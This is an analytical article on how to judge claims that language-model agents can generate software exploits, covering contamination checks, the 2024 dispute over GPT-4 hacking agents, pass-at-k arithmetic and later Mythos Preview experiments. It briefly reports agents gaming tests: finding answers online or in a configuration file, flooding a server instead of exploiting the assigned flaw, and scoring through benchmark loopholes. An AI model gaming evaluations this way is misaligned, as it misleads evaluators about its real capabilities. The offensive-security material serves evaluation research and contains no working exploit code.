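An exploit that fails on a given program is not a working exploit for that program. Getting it to work on another version may mean working out the memory layout again. Researchers were automating this kind of work before language models could do it. In *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) count "exploit transfer" tools, which reuse or adapt existing exploits, as a branch of classical automated exploitation. Their examples include ShellSwap (2017) and AEM (2023).

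It can also be unclear whether a system was adapting existing material. *AXE* (2026) points out that some systems described as generating exploits from CVE entries receive entries that already include exploitation details. Patches can reveal more than the location of a flaw. Lee and Brumley left the original patches intact in their test and acknowledge that many include a small test program that triggers a basic effect of the flaw, so a system that starts from such a patch has less work to do.

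A reasonable test is to run the published exploit unchanged against the same target. If it works, the system needed only to run it. If it fails, the evaluator can check what the system changed. Changing only settings, such as an address or file name, is little more than known-step search. A new method of gaining control should be called generation, even if the system had read every published exploit for the flaw. Many cases will fall in between, and a report should call those "adapted" and describe what changed.

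A model can write new exploit code even for an old flaw that already has public exploits. Mythos Preview did this for a V8 flaw from 2023, using a method it had not copied from the existing exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the public exploits worked only some of the time, while the model's worked almost every time. Lee, of *ExploitBench*, had once discussed the same plan with someone who had written an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. He knew of no public information about the technique.

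### Checking what a system did

A success rate alone does not show whether an agent scanned, searched through known steps or wrote new exploit code. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers, notes that final success does not show whether an agent used its evidence faithfully or stayed within its task. Several checks can narrow the possibilities, but each has a gap that another must cover.

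One obvious way to rule out lookups is to cut off web access. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the records of its own tests for cheating. On Cybench, a set of 40 problems from hacking contests, it found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a problem by finding the answer or a walkthrough online, and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. Such cases were fairly rare, but lookups can affect scores more on other tests. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, cites a finding by Scale AI that blocking a single website, which hosted many benchmarks, lowered models' scores by about 15%.

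Blocking the web completely makes a test less realistic, because real attackers use it for ordinary things like reading manuals. CAISI now lets agents in its security tests install software and visit a list of approved sites. In one of those tests, they may download the target's source code but may not look up exploit code or detailed analyses of the flaw. Blocking the web also doesn't stop agents from finding answers left inside the test. CAISI once discovered that agents had found a solution in a configuration file.

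It also does not remove what a model memorised in training, so testers need flaws disclosed after the model's training data ends. Anthropic tried this with smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and pay out money. Ten models together exploited 207 of 405 contracts, or 51.1%. Three of the models together exploited 19, or 55.8%, of the contracts that real attackers had first exploited after the models' training data ended. The newer set was small, so the rise means little, but a large drop would have suggested that the models were relying on memory. In a later version with 12 newer contracts, Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview exploited every one within eight attempts. The models had to find those flaws themselves, so this was work of the highest grade, though on a special kind of program.

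Testing a model on flaws disclosed after its training data ends keeps it from recalling them, but newer models may have trained on those disclosures. *AXE* raises this problem for a system called PenForge, whose model had training data that extended past the disclosure of the flaws in its test. A model with web access could also look up a recent flaw, so testers need to control for both training data and web search.

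Comparing a system's output with published exploits can catch direct copying. Lee and Brumley made copying harder by changing the program's memory layout between rounds and giving credit only for exploits that worked in every round. Models submitted 429 programs containing a fixed memory address, either guessed or leaked from an earlier run, and none earned credit. An address copied from a published exploit would have failed for the same reason. The models still seemed to draw on general techniques from their training, as a human expert would. Lee and Brumley do not claim to have ruled out memorised exploits in every case.

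The most informative check is to read the transcript, the record of what the agent did at each step. When CAISI read its transcripts, it found that in one case GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server by exploiting a particular flaw, but had instead sent endless random data until the server stopped responding. The automatic scorer counted this as a success, although flooding a server is an old method that needs no exploit for the flaw.

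Wang and colleagues included a transcript check in their scoring. In their test, an agent had to turn a crashing input into an exploit and retrieve a secret string. A second AI system then read the whole run to check that the agent had used the intended flaw and had not reproduced a known public exploit. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret in 226 tasks, but only 157 of those passed the check. Claude Opus 4.6 judged those runs and agreed with human experts on 56 of 58 sample runs. In the other two, it accepted an exploit for an unrelated flaw, so 157 may be slightly too high.

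The 69 rejected runs may be at least as impressive as the accepted ones. Agents often noticed a more useful flaw near the one they had been given, and in rarer cases they decided the given flaw was useless and looked for another. Finding a different flaw is closer to the highest grade than the assigned task was. But the researchers warn that agents may already have known about flaws in old versions of the software. Only someone reading the transcript could tell whether an agent discovered a flaw or remembered it, and even the transcript might not be enough.

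Finally, testers can run existing tools on the same targets. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* reports that scanners exploited none of the flaws in the GPT-4 experiment. This is good evidence that the agent did more than those scanners could, but much weaker evidence that it wrote its own exploits, because a scanner does not search the web for someone else's code and run it. A fairer comparison would be a simple script with access to every public exploit for those flaws.

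## A worked case: the 2024 dispute over GPT-4 agents

In 2024, a group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign published three experiments, including the one Rohlf described as an "intelligent scanner and crawler." GPT-4 is long out of date, but people still argue about newer systems in much the same way. This dispute is unusually easy to check because the numbers are small and Rohlf set out his objections in detail.

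### Fifteen flaws in home-made websites

The February paper, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), describes an agent attacking websites that the researchers had built and kept off the public internet. The sites contained 15 vulnerabilities. GPT-4 had a browser, a terminal, a tool for running Python code and six general guides to web hacking. The researchers prompted it to be creative and to try a new strategy after a failure, but did not tell it which vulnerability to look for. For each vulnerability, the agent had ten minutes to reach a goal, such as stealing a user's private information.

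The agent had five attempts at each vulnerability and solved 11 of the 15 at least once. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, solved one, and eight open-source models solved none. Without the guides and the detailed prompt, GPT-4's score fell from 11 (73%) to two (13%).

The team then tried about 50 live websites, leaving out those unlikely to be vulnerable and favouring old ones that looked neglected. GPT-4 found one flaw, which would let an attacker plant a script in a page for other visitors' browsers to run. The site recorded no personal information, so the team saw no concrete harm.

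The agent's success on one of 50 live sites isn't comparable with its finding 11 of 15 flaws on home-made sites. Every home-made site had a flaw to find, but nobody knows how many of the live ones did. The agent missed nothing if only one live site was vulnerable, but it missed 29 if 30 were.

Rohlf responded on 19 February. He thought the live result was weak because the team had picked sites likely to be vulnerable, and he wrote that the one flaw found was not exploitable. The paper reports only that the site held no personal data, not that the flaw was unexploitable.

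Rohlf's better objection was that the researchers did not compare their agent with existing tools such as sqlmap and Burp, a toolkit for testing websites. These tools can find and exploit the same kinds of flaws by brute force. One of the hardest tasks was an SQL injection on a site that returned no error messages, and Rohlf pointed out that sqlmap had automated such attacks for years. Another task was guessing a username and password, which takes no intelligence if the attacker has a good list.

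Rohlf also judged that the agent needed about as many requests as older tools, or possibly slightly fewer. This comparison is unreliable because he assumed that each "function call" in the paper was one web request. The paper uses the term for a model's use of a tool, and one use can run a script that sends many requests. Running sqlmap on the database tasks would have settled the comparison for those tasks.

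### Fifteen published flaws

In April, Fang and colleagues moved on to real open-source software. They took 14 vulnerabilities from the CVE catalogue and one, called ACIDRain, from a 2017 academic paper. Most were in web applications, but the set also included a Python package and runc, a program that runs software in isolated containers. They set up vulnerable copies of the software on their own machines. The agent was only 91 lines of code, and its tools included web search.

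With the CVE descriptions, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (86.7%) at least once in five attempts, and it succeeded in 40% of all attempts. Without the descriptions, it exploited one flaw (7%). Nine other models, including GPT-3.5, exploited none even with the descriptions.

The agent failed in two cases. In Iris, a web application, it could not navigate the menus. The other failure involved Hertzbeat, a monitoring program. The vulnerability's detailed description was in Chinese, and the researchers suspected that this confused the agent because its prompt was in English.

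The paper also reports a score of 0% for two existing tools, the website scanner ZAP and the exploit collection Metasploit. This result is much less informative than the zeros for the other models. The researchers could not run the tools on several of the flaws, such as those in Python packages, so some of the failures were tests that never took place. They also state that the tools cannot exploit vulnerabilities autonomously, which would make a zero for autonomous exploitation certain before the experiment began.

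Another figure in the paper conflicts with the paper's own counts. Without a description, GPT-4 could at least identify the right vulnerability in five of 15 cases, or 33.3%. The researchers also report that it identified 55.6% of the vulnerabilities published after its training data ended. There were 11 of those, and no whole number out of 11 gives 55.6%. Five would be 45.5% and six would be 54.5%. The researchers may have divided by the wrong total, since five out of nine is 55.6% and GPT-4 exploited nine of the 11 when it had the descriptions. Whatever the cause, it would be wrong to quote 55.6% as a share of the 11.

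### What five attempts do to a score

The share of tasks that a system solves at least once in k attempts is called pass at k. The 86.7% is a pass at 5, and the 40% is a pass at 1. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.4 and k = 5, this comes to

1 − 0.6⁵ = 1 − 0.078 = 0.922

If every attempt on every flaw had a 40% chance of success, GPT-4 should have solved about 92% of the flaws, or nearly 14 of the 15.

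The formula's answer is too high when some flaws are harder than others. Suppose there are two flaws, and GPT-4 succeeds 80% of the time on one and never on the other. Its average is still 40%. In five attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve the easy flaw and never the hard one, so pass at 5 is about 50%. Repeated successes on the easy flaw raise the average but not the number of flaws solved.

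The February paper gives a success rate for each flaw, which makes the effect visible:

| Successes in five attempts | Number of flaws | Total successes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 |
| All | 15 | 32 |

The agent succeeded in 32 of 75 attempts, or 42.7%. If all the flaws had been equally hard, five attempts at each should have solved about 94% of them. The actual figure was 73%, because 22 of the 32 successes were on five easy flaws and the agent never solved four others.

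In April the gap was smaller. GPT-4 solved 86.7% of the flaws, against an expected 92%. Uneven difficulty probably contributed, since some flaws took far more steps than others. But with only 15 flaws, chance could also explain the gap. If every attempt had a 40% chance of success, GPT-4 would still solve 13 or fewer about one time in three.

The table also shows that a pass at 5 might not be repeatable, since three of the 11 solved flaws were solved in only one of five attempts. If the agent's true chance of solving such a flaw is 20% per attempt, another five attempts would all fail about a third of the time.

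Fang and colleagues argued that pass at 5 is the better measure of danger because an attacker needs to succeed only once. This is reasonable for websites, partly because, as Rohlf noted, a failed request rarely disrupts a web server, and sites on the public internet often receive tens of thousands of similar requests within minutes. But an attacker still has to recognise which attempt worked, and in the April experiment people did that by reading the results.

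The cost of a success should be calculated from the per-attempt success rate. Fang and colleagues put the average April attempt at $3.52, so at a success rate of 40%, each success cost $3.52/0.40 = $8.80. They estimated that a human expert would cost $25 per flaw. Their GPT-4 figure covers only tokens and leaves out the time they spent setting up targets and checking results.

### The exploits that were already online

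Rohlf published his second critique on 21 April. He mainly argued that an agent with web search could look up the answers. He had searched and found public exploits for 11 of the vulnerabilities. Most were a few lines long, and the US government's National Vulnerability Database linked to them. That database page was often the first result on Google.

Rohlf counted 11 flaws with an exploit on the web. The paper also counts 11, but those are the flaws published after GPT-4's training data ended, which were too recent for the model to have memorised. Rohlf does not list his 11, though two groups of 11 drawn from the same 15 flaws must share at least seven.

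The researchers' best evidence against memorisation is that GPT-4 solved nine of the 11 recent flaws, or 82%, so it was not just repeating its training data. But at least five of those nine had public exploits that the agent could have found by searching, which weakens this evidence.

The same arithmetic also limits how many of GPT-4's successes Rohlf's explanation can cover. GPT-4 exploited 13 flaws, and Rohlf found exploits for only 11, so he found none for at least two of the flaws it exploited. The number is probably three or more, because Rohlf describes a public exploit for Hertzbeat, where GPT-4 failed. If that exploit was among his 11, he found exploits for at most ten of the 13.

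ACIDRain, an attack on the timing of database operations, is probably one of the exceptions, since it has no CVE entry to link to an exploit. The researchers report that GPT-4 explored a shop's checkout page and wrote Python code for the attack, which sounds like exploit generation. But ACIDRain had been public since 2017, so the model may have learned the method in training, and the agent could also have searched for the academic paper.

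Rohlf also ran his own test, giving GPT-4 a CVE description without internet access and asking for an exploit. It failed because the description lacked one technical detail that the public exploits included. That detail suggests he was testing the runc flaw, for which Fang and colleagues' agent needed fewer steps than for any other, an average of 10.6. The agent would be expected to need few steps if it had found instructions online.

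Still, Rohlf's example covers one flaw, and he does not report how many times he tried. He also doesn't mention giving GPT-4 a copy of the program to experiment on. An agent with a terminal and a vulnerable copy might have found the missing detail by trial and error. Repeating the original experiment with web search switched off and everything else unchanged would have settled the question, but neither side reported doing so. Researchers now take the problem more seriously. For example, *VEX-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can judge how exploitable a flaw is, treats web access as a potential leak of the answers.

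The failures of the other nine models don't settle the question either. Having the right tools was not enough, since GPT-3.5 and the open-source models could not do the task at all. But the researchers thought these models were much worse at using tools, and a model that can't use a browser properly will fail even if a search would turn up a complete exploit.

### Two readings of the fall to 7%

Fang and colleagues thought the agent's sharp drop in success without CVE descriptions showed that finding a vulnerability is harder than exploiting it. The drop could also be explained by the agent relying on public exploits, because without a description it wouldn't know which exploit to look up.

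Without descriptions, GPT-4 identified the right vulnerability in five cases but exploited only one of them. This seems at first to favour the rival explanation, because if finding the flaw were the only hard part, GPT-4 should have exploited most of the five, as it did when the researchers gave it the descriptions.

But the five flaws were counted by pass at 5, so the agent may have identified each one in only one of its five attempts. It would then have had only one chance to exploit each flaw. At the usual 40% rate, one chance at each of the five flaws would produce two exploits on average, and one or none about a third of the time. A single exploit is therefore not surprising under either explanation.

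The agent's behaviour suggests a further cause. Without a description, it tended to stay with one type of attack. For instance, it would keep trying variations on SQL injection on a site with a different flaw. The researchers concluded that a planner and a set of specialised agents might do better, and tested this next.

### Why the prompts stayed private

The researchers did not publish transcripts of the April runs, which could have shown whether the agent copied exploits from the web. They did not publish the prompts or the code either. They said that OpenAI had asked them not to release the prompts publicly, and they offered to share them on request. In February they had argued that a full release would do more harm than good, and that security researchers often describe a method without giving detailed instructions.

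Rohlf was unconvinced, writing that these were old kinds of attack on flaws that were already public, and that people should assume criminals had similar tools. Both positions are defensible about the prompts, but OpenAI's request, as the paper describes it, covered only the prompts. The researchers could have published a list of the web pages the agent visited for each flaw, which would have answered Rohlf's main question without helping attackers much.

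Secrecy limits what a reader can conclude from the result, but it doesn't make the result false. *LLMs as Hackers* (2023), a study of agents that try to gain higher privileges on Linux machines, compares similar systems and lists all three Illinois papers as having neither code nor prompts available.

Rohlf also overreached in places. He claimed in his title that agents cannot exploit such flaws, but one failed test with GPT-4 is nowhere near enough to establish that. In the body of his post, he made a narrower claim about the paper's evidence, arguing that it "does not prove or demonstrate" automatic exploit generation. He also wrote that language models help defenders by orders of magnitude more than attackers, but gave no data.

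### Teams of agents and "zero-days"

The researchers do not appear to have published a direct reply to Rohlf. Their next paper, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), came out in June and addressed part of his objection. This time they made sure the agents did not look up the vulnerabilities, through search engines or otherwise.

In the new system, one GPT-4 agent explored the website and made a plan, and another chose among six specialist agents, each with its own tools, prompt and guides. One specialist handled SQL injection, for example, and another ran the scanner ZAP. The agents received no description of the flaw. The team reported a pass at 5 of 53% and a pass at 1 of 33.3%. If the flaws had been equally hard, a 33.3% chance per attempt would have given a pass at 5 of about 87%, so their difficulty was very uneven.

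The paper reports 15 flaws, but its tables list 14. A conference version with the same title (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2026) gives the number as 14 and reports lower scores, 42% and 18%. It replaces two of the original flaws and includes only flaws that the researchers could exploit by hand, which may explain part of the drop. The system's SQL specialist had meanwhile gained sqlmap, a tool the team had left out in June because it did not fit OpenAI's ten-minute limit. Neither version tests sqlmap alone, so Rohlf's complaint from February still applies.

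The word "zero-day" in the title caused more trouble. All the flaws in the tables had public CVE entries, dated February to May 2024. The researchers used the word to mean vulnerabilities unknown to whoever runs the system, and simulated this by withholding the descriptions from the agents. This is a legitimate way to test whether agents can find flaws, but the flaws were not zero-days in the usual sense. *AutoPentest* (2025), which describes another multi-agent hacking system, calls them "so-called" zero-days.

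Others took the title at face value. New Atlas' *GPT-4 autonomously hacks zero-day security flaws with 53% success rate* said the flaws were previously unknown. It also said GPT-4 had exploited 87% of critical-severity flaws in the April experiment, but only two of those 15 flaws were rated critical, and GPT-4 failed on one of them, Hertzbeat. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* also wrongly describes the zero-day flaws as unpublished. It adds that earlier exploit generation needed source code and days of computation, but in 2008 Brumley and colleagues generated exploits from executable files in minutes.

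One run may have produced a real discovery. An agent working on flusity, a content-management program, exploited a flaw of the same type as the one in the CVE entry but in a different part of the program. The paper does not say whether anyone had already reported this second flaw.

Four flaws appeared in both the April and the later experiments, and one of them shows how much a description can help. A ticket-reservation program called alf.io revealed a secret key to anyone who visited a certain address. Rohlf thought the exploit amounted to requesting that address and reading the reply. In April, GPT-4 exploited the flaw with the help of the CVE description and web search. Zhu and colleagues report that their team of agents could not, because the website never mentioned the address. The hard part was knowing the address, which the agents had no way to work out.

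The follow-up also came close to running the missing experiment when the researchers tested their April agent, with descriptions, on the new flaws for comparison. Its pass at 5 was about 1.4 times the team's 53%, or roughly 74%. If this agent was also barred from looking things up, the result would answer much of Rohlf's objection, because it would mean GPT-4 could exploit most of the flaws from descriptions alone, but the paper does not make clear whether it was. Zhu and colleagues add that their version of this agent also received the vulnerable addresses, which for a flaw like the one in alf.io would be most of the exploit.

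The agents were kept off search engines but could still use other people's methods, because the researchers had collected five or six documents for each specialist. Removing these documents cut the June pass at 1 to a quarter. The documents that Zhu and colleagues list are general guides rather than exploits for particular programs. OpenAI's later model o3 did slightly worse than GPT-4 in the same system. In 30% of its attempts, it copied commands from the guides without adapting them to the website, and often requested pages that did not exist.

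Daniel Kang, who worked on all three papers, came closest to answering the scanner comparison in an interview for IT Brew's *Teams of GPT-4 agents prove adept at autonomously exploiting zero days* (2024). He said the leading AI companies were wrong to describe their models as no better than automatic scanning tools at finding vulnerabilities, because they had tested chatbots that could not reach the website themselves. He was talking about the companies rather than Rohlf. Kang later criticised the field's tests himself, and a summary of his *CVE-Bench* (2025) calls earlier sets of vulnerabilities unrepresentative.

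### What the experiments supported

If "autonomous exploitation" means carrying out an attack on a chosen flaw without help during the attempt, the April experiment supports the claim, because GPT-4 did this for 13 flaws. People chose the flaws, set up the targets and judged the results, but they did not guide the agent while it worked. Under CERT/CC's broad definition of an exploit, it does not matter whether the agent wrote the code or found it.

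"Scanner" was also the wrong word, because a scanner only looks for flaws and GPT-4 went on to exploit them. Doing so with published code takes much less skill than writing an exploit.

Automatic exploit generation requires that no person wrote the exploit, and the April experiment did not establish that. For most of the 13 successes, someone had already published an exploit. The agent probably wrote some code of its own, at least for ACIDRain, but without transcripts nobody outside the team can tell which successes involved new work rather than copying. Despite its sceptical headline, ITPro's *AI’s use as a hacking tool has been overhyped* reported as fact that GPT-4 had successfully written exploits, which Rohlf disputed.

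The February experiment is better evidence of exploit generation in one respect. The researchers used their own websites, the agent did not know which flaws they contained, and the guides had no instructions for attacking these sites, so GPT-4 had to find each flaw and fit an attack to it. But the attacks were standard, and the researchers suspected that GPT-4 had seen the easiest ones many times in training. Much of the agent's work was a guided search through known steps, and without a comparison with sqlmap it is hard to say how much the guidance added.

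None of the three papers showed autonomous hacking in the sense of a whole break-in. The agents did not choose a victim, move from one machine to the next, or have to avoid detection. Fang and colleagues acknowledged in June that an attacker must usually move further into a network to cause harm.

On the evidence available in April 2024, Rohlf was right that the paper had not demonstrated exploit generation, and the researchers were right that GPT-4 could do something the other models they tested could not. The dispute is no longer a guide to what models can do, since Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, built its eight Firefox exploits autonomously.

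## What the system was given at the start

In the April 2024 experiment, GPT-4's score fell from 87% to 7% when it wasn't given a few sentences of description. The model, tools and targets stayed the same. Success rates are therefore hard to compare unless the systems started with the same information. The table lists the common starting points, roughly from least to most help.

| Starting information | Work it removes | Who starts with it |
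|---|---|---|
| A running target | Choosing a target | An outsider attacking a company's website |
| Source code | Guessing how the program works inside | Anyone attacking open-source software |
| A pointer to the relevant function | Searching the rest of the code | Someone with a tip about where the flaw is |
| A CVE description | Learning that the flaw exists and what type it is | Anyone who reads the public catalogue |
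| A patch | Locating the programmer's mistake | An attacker racing against users' updates |
| A crashing input | Working out how to reach and trigger the flaw | Someone who has obtained a detailed bug report |
| A published exploit | Almost everything except aiming it | A criminal with little expertise |

The order is only rough, because some CVE descriptions name the faulty function and others hardly mention the flaw. Many tests also combine several of these. *CyberGym* (2025), a large test based on old flaws, has four levels, and at each one the agent must produce an input that crashes the program. At the lowest level, the agent has only the source code from before the fix. The second level adds a description of the flaw, the third a record of where the program was when a known input crashed it, and the fourth the patch and the fixed program. ExploitGym supplies a crashing input at the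 start, and ExploitBench supplies the patch.

*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) calls the CyberGym level that supplies the code and a description of the bug the most realistic, because a developer who receives a bug report has both. That reasoning fits defenders, but someone attacking open-source software often has the patch too, since projects publish their fixes. A test that supplies the patch is therefore just as realistic for judging danger.

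It also matters whether the agent can check its own work. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) explains that CyberGym's checker runs every submission on the fixed program, even at levels where the agent cannot inspect that program. An agent that has both the vulnerable and the fixed versions, as in the Firefox experiment, can run the same check itself.

*AgentCyberRange* (2026) uses similar levels of information for its website tasks. The agent first has only the site's address, then learns which pages are vulnerable, and finally learns the type of flaw on each. *BountyBench* (2025) is near the end of the scale where the agent gets the most information. Its exploit task models a company checking an outsider's bug report. Such reports list the steps for reproducing the flaw, though often unclearly.

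A rumour about a flaw may be enough for an AI system to find an exploit. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an open-source developer whose AI agents could find an exploit from a rough idea of what the flaw was about. The developer could have used the exploit well before the patch was public. This is one anecdote, with no count of the rumours that led nowhere.

### The same websites with and without a description

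Kang and colleagues built CVE-Bench partly to compare two of these starting points. It contains 40 web applications with critical flaws that entered the CVE catalogue in May and June 2024. In one setting, the agent receives the site's address and eight possible goals, such as stealing a file or logging in as the administrator. In the other, it also receives the flaw's CVE description. The researchers ran three agent systems on OpenAI's GPT-4o, five times each.

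The paper's results section gives a best score of 13% without descriptions and 25% with them, but its introduction gives 13% as the best score with descriptions. Because the two sections conflict, neither version is safe to quote.

One of the three systems, AutoGPT, did better without descriptions of the flaws. The researchers found that it sometimes came across an easier flaw than the catalogued one. On a payroll system, for example, it got in through the login form, although the catalogued flaw was on another page. CVE-Bench accepts any of the eight goals by any route, so a description can lower a score by directing the agent to a harder route.

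The group released *CVE-Bench v2.0*, which closed loopholes that had let agents score without a real attack, and success rates fell. In *CyberEvolver*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran four models on version 2.1. They compared a simple agent with a harness that rewrites its own prompts and tools after each failure, allowing both up to 16 attempts at each flaw. The table shows how many of the 40 flaws each model exploited at least once.

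| Model | Simple agent, no description | Simple agent, description | Self-revising harness, no description |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 6 | 11 | 10 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 8 | 15 | 15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 7 | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6 | 11 | 13 |
| Total | 27 | 49 | 49 |

Giving the simple agent the description nearly doubled its total. Switching to the better harness without a description raised the total just as much, so a report that leaves out the harness can mislead readers as badly as one that leaves out the starting information.

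The description also made repeated attempts more useful. Going from one attempt to 16 raised the simple agent's average from about 15% to 17% without a description, and from 19% to 31% with one. This is probably because an agent with a description can use each attempt to try another way of exploiting the flaw, while an agent without one keeps missing the same flaws.

### What it is worth to know that a flaw exists

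An agent with source code can read how a program works instead of guessing from the program's output. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 explored the code of Firefox's JavaScript engine for twenty minutes before reporting its first flaw there, which three researchers then confirmed.

SCONE-bench, the smart-contract test in which ten models together exploited 207 of 405 contracts, also gives the agent source code, along with details such as the contract's balance. The agent has an hour to find a flaw and write a script that makes a profit from it. Real attackers can see the same information, because the code is public. But thieves had already robbed all 405 contracts, so the agent always had an exploitable flaw to find.

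To see what happens without that guarantee, Anthropic's researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. They worked on a simulated copy of the blockchain, so nobody lost money. Both models found two new flaws, from which they could have taken $3,694. Each GPT-5 run cost $1.22 on average, which adds up to

2,849 × $1.22 ≈ $3,476.

That left a profit of $218, or $109 per flaw. The success rate had dropped from about half to two in 2,849, presumably mostly because few of the contracts had a profitable flaw. Nobody knows how many flaws the models missed. An attacker with a list of vulnerable contracts would have avoided nearly all of the cost. A real attacker independently found one of the two flaws four days later and took about $1,000, so the search was realistic in at least one respect.

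ZeroDayBench also tests models on flaws they have not seen before, but the task is to find and patch them. A correct patch is good evidence that a model understood the flaw. A ZeroDayBench score does not measure exploitation, though, because exploiting the same flaw might require getting past several mitigations, which patching does not.

### Recognising a flaw and finding one

In April 2026, the information given to a system at the start became the subject of a public argument. Anthropic had limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because the model could find and exploit zero-days. Anthropic's examples included a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD and a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, two operating systems whose code is public. Fort replied in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models could recover much of the same analysis. Fort founded AISLE, a company with its own AI system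 for finding flaws.

Fort extracted the faulty FreeBSD function, added some notes on its context, and asked eight models to assess it. All eight found the overflow, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. The notes helped, since Fort mentioned in them that a particular length came from data an outsider sends. That length caused the overflow. The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one of the eight models, also a small one, recovered the whole chain of reasoning.

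*Needles and haystacks* (2026), from another security company, Semgrep, measured how much it helped to isolate the function. Semgrep ran each of five models eight times on the whole file containing each flaw, then eight times on the function alone. For FreeBSD, the three flagship models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) made the flaw their main finding in 2 of 24 runs on the whole file and in all 24 runs on the function alone. For OpenBSD, a model put the right function first and explained part of the problem in only one of the 40 whole-file runs.

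Semgrep somewhat overstated its case. It said Fort's method told the model precisely how the flaw works, but Fort's account of the prompt doesn't go that far. Semgrep also tested whole files because Anthropic's method went file by file, but giving a model the right file is still a large hint when an operating system has many thousands of them. Neither Semgrep nor Fort's company ran Mythos Preview. Both compared other models' answers with Anthropic's description of what Mythos had done.

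The strongest evidence against the small models came from a follow-up that Fort ran in response to a critic. Fort tested six models on the FreeBSD function, running each three times on the faulty version and three times on the repaired one. The models reported the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty version, but they correctly reported no flaw in only 6 of the 18 runs on the repaired version. One small model, GPT-OSS-120b, was correct in all three of its runs on the repaired version, while three of the others were wrong in all of theirs.

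False alarms matter much more in a large codebase than in a test on one function. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of them faulty, and a model always spots the fault but also raises a false alarm on 1% of the sound functions. The number of false alarms is

0.01 × 9,999 ≈ 100.

Only about one report in 101 would be real. At the two-in-three rate from Fort's follow-up, there would be more than 6,600 false alarms. That rate is probably too high for ordinary code, because a recently repaired function looks more suspicious than most, but even a much lower rate would leave many reports to check.

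Fort acknowledged that these tests did not measure whether a model could find flaws in a whole codebase, but argued that a well-designed harness could direct a model to the relevant code. The harness would divide the code into functions, show each one to a cheap model, and filter the reports, turning one hard search into thousands of easy questions. This is plausible, and it makes filtering the main difficulty. A model that can write working exploits can filter the reports very well, because a false alarm will not yield a working exploit.

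Results on new flaws would be better evidence than any test on old ones. Fort's later post, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, gives a public count of three CVEs each for AISLE and Anthropic in one FreeBSD release cycle. Fort has a product to promote, and AISLE has used a range of models, including Anthropic's. The count is therefore stronger evidence that a good harness can find new flaws without Mythos than it is for the claim about small models. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that when AISLE followed up with smaller models, it rediscovered only the simpler FreeBSD flaw.

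Epoch AI, a research organisation, treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate abilities in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen security tests, most of which measure exploitation, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 level, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in model credits to the effort, and older models might have found many of them with that much extra searching. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data.

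Fort was right that a small model can recognise some serious flaws when someone shows it the code, but Semgrep's results show how much of the work of finding flaws is left out when the code is supplied. Neither Fort's results nor Semgrep's settle how far ahead Mythos was at finding flaws. Its lead in writing exploits was never really in dispute. Fort agreed that Mythos stood out there, and although Fort's models described how an attack on FreeBSD might work, Fort did not have them build one.

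### Starting from a patch

Giving a system the patch for a bug removes most of the work of finding it. For their Firefox experiment, Xiao and colleagues used fixes from versions 148 and 149, released in February and March 2026. Each model received the code change, two builds, the name of the affected component and Mozilla's severity rating. They removed the test that Mozilla's programmers wrote to check the fix, and withheld the security advisory and the original bug report.

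Six models had three attempts at each of the 18 flaws. Claude Opus 4.5 produced crashing inputs for two flaws, Opus 4.8 for 11 and Mythos Preview for 14. Mythos produced its first in about 12 minutes and 13 within 40 minutes, but the last took about three hours. When the researchers gave the three best models 50 attempts at each flaw, Mythos succeeded every time on seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 did so on only one each.

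The difference between the models grew when they had to turn crashes into exploits. Mythos wrote its eight exploits in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour, including the time it took to produce the crash. Opus 4.8 wrote two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote one each, and the other two models wrote none. The target was the JavaScript engine running alone, so an attack on the full browser would usually need further exploits.

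Xiao and colleagues report dollar costs for a second experiment, on 21 flaws in the Windows kernel (the core of the operating system), but not for Firefox. Microsoft does not publish its source code, so the models worked from the executable files before and after each patch, an automatic reconstruction of the code, a list of the functions that had changed, and Microsoft's short advisory. The agent could also test its attempts on a live Windows machine.

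Mythos crashed Windows with 18 of the 21 flaws, in under six hours and for about $2,200. It then turned eight of those flaws into exploits that give an ordinary user's account full control of the machine. These cost $15,700 in total, or nearly $2,000 each, and no other model produced one. Mythos evidently managed without source code, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show how much the lack of it mattered.

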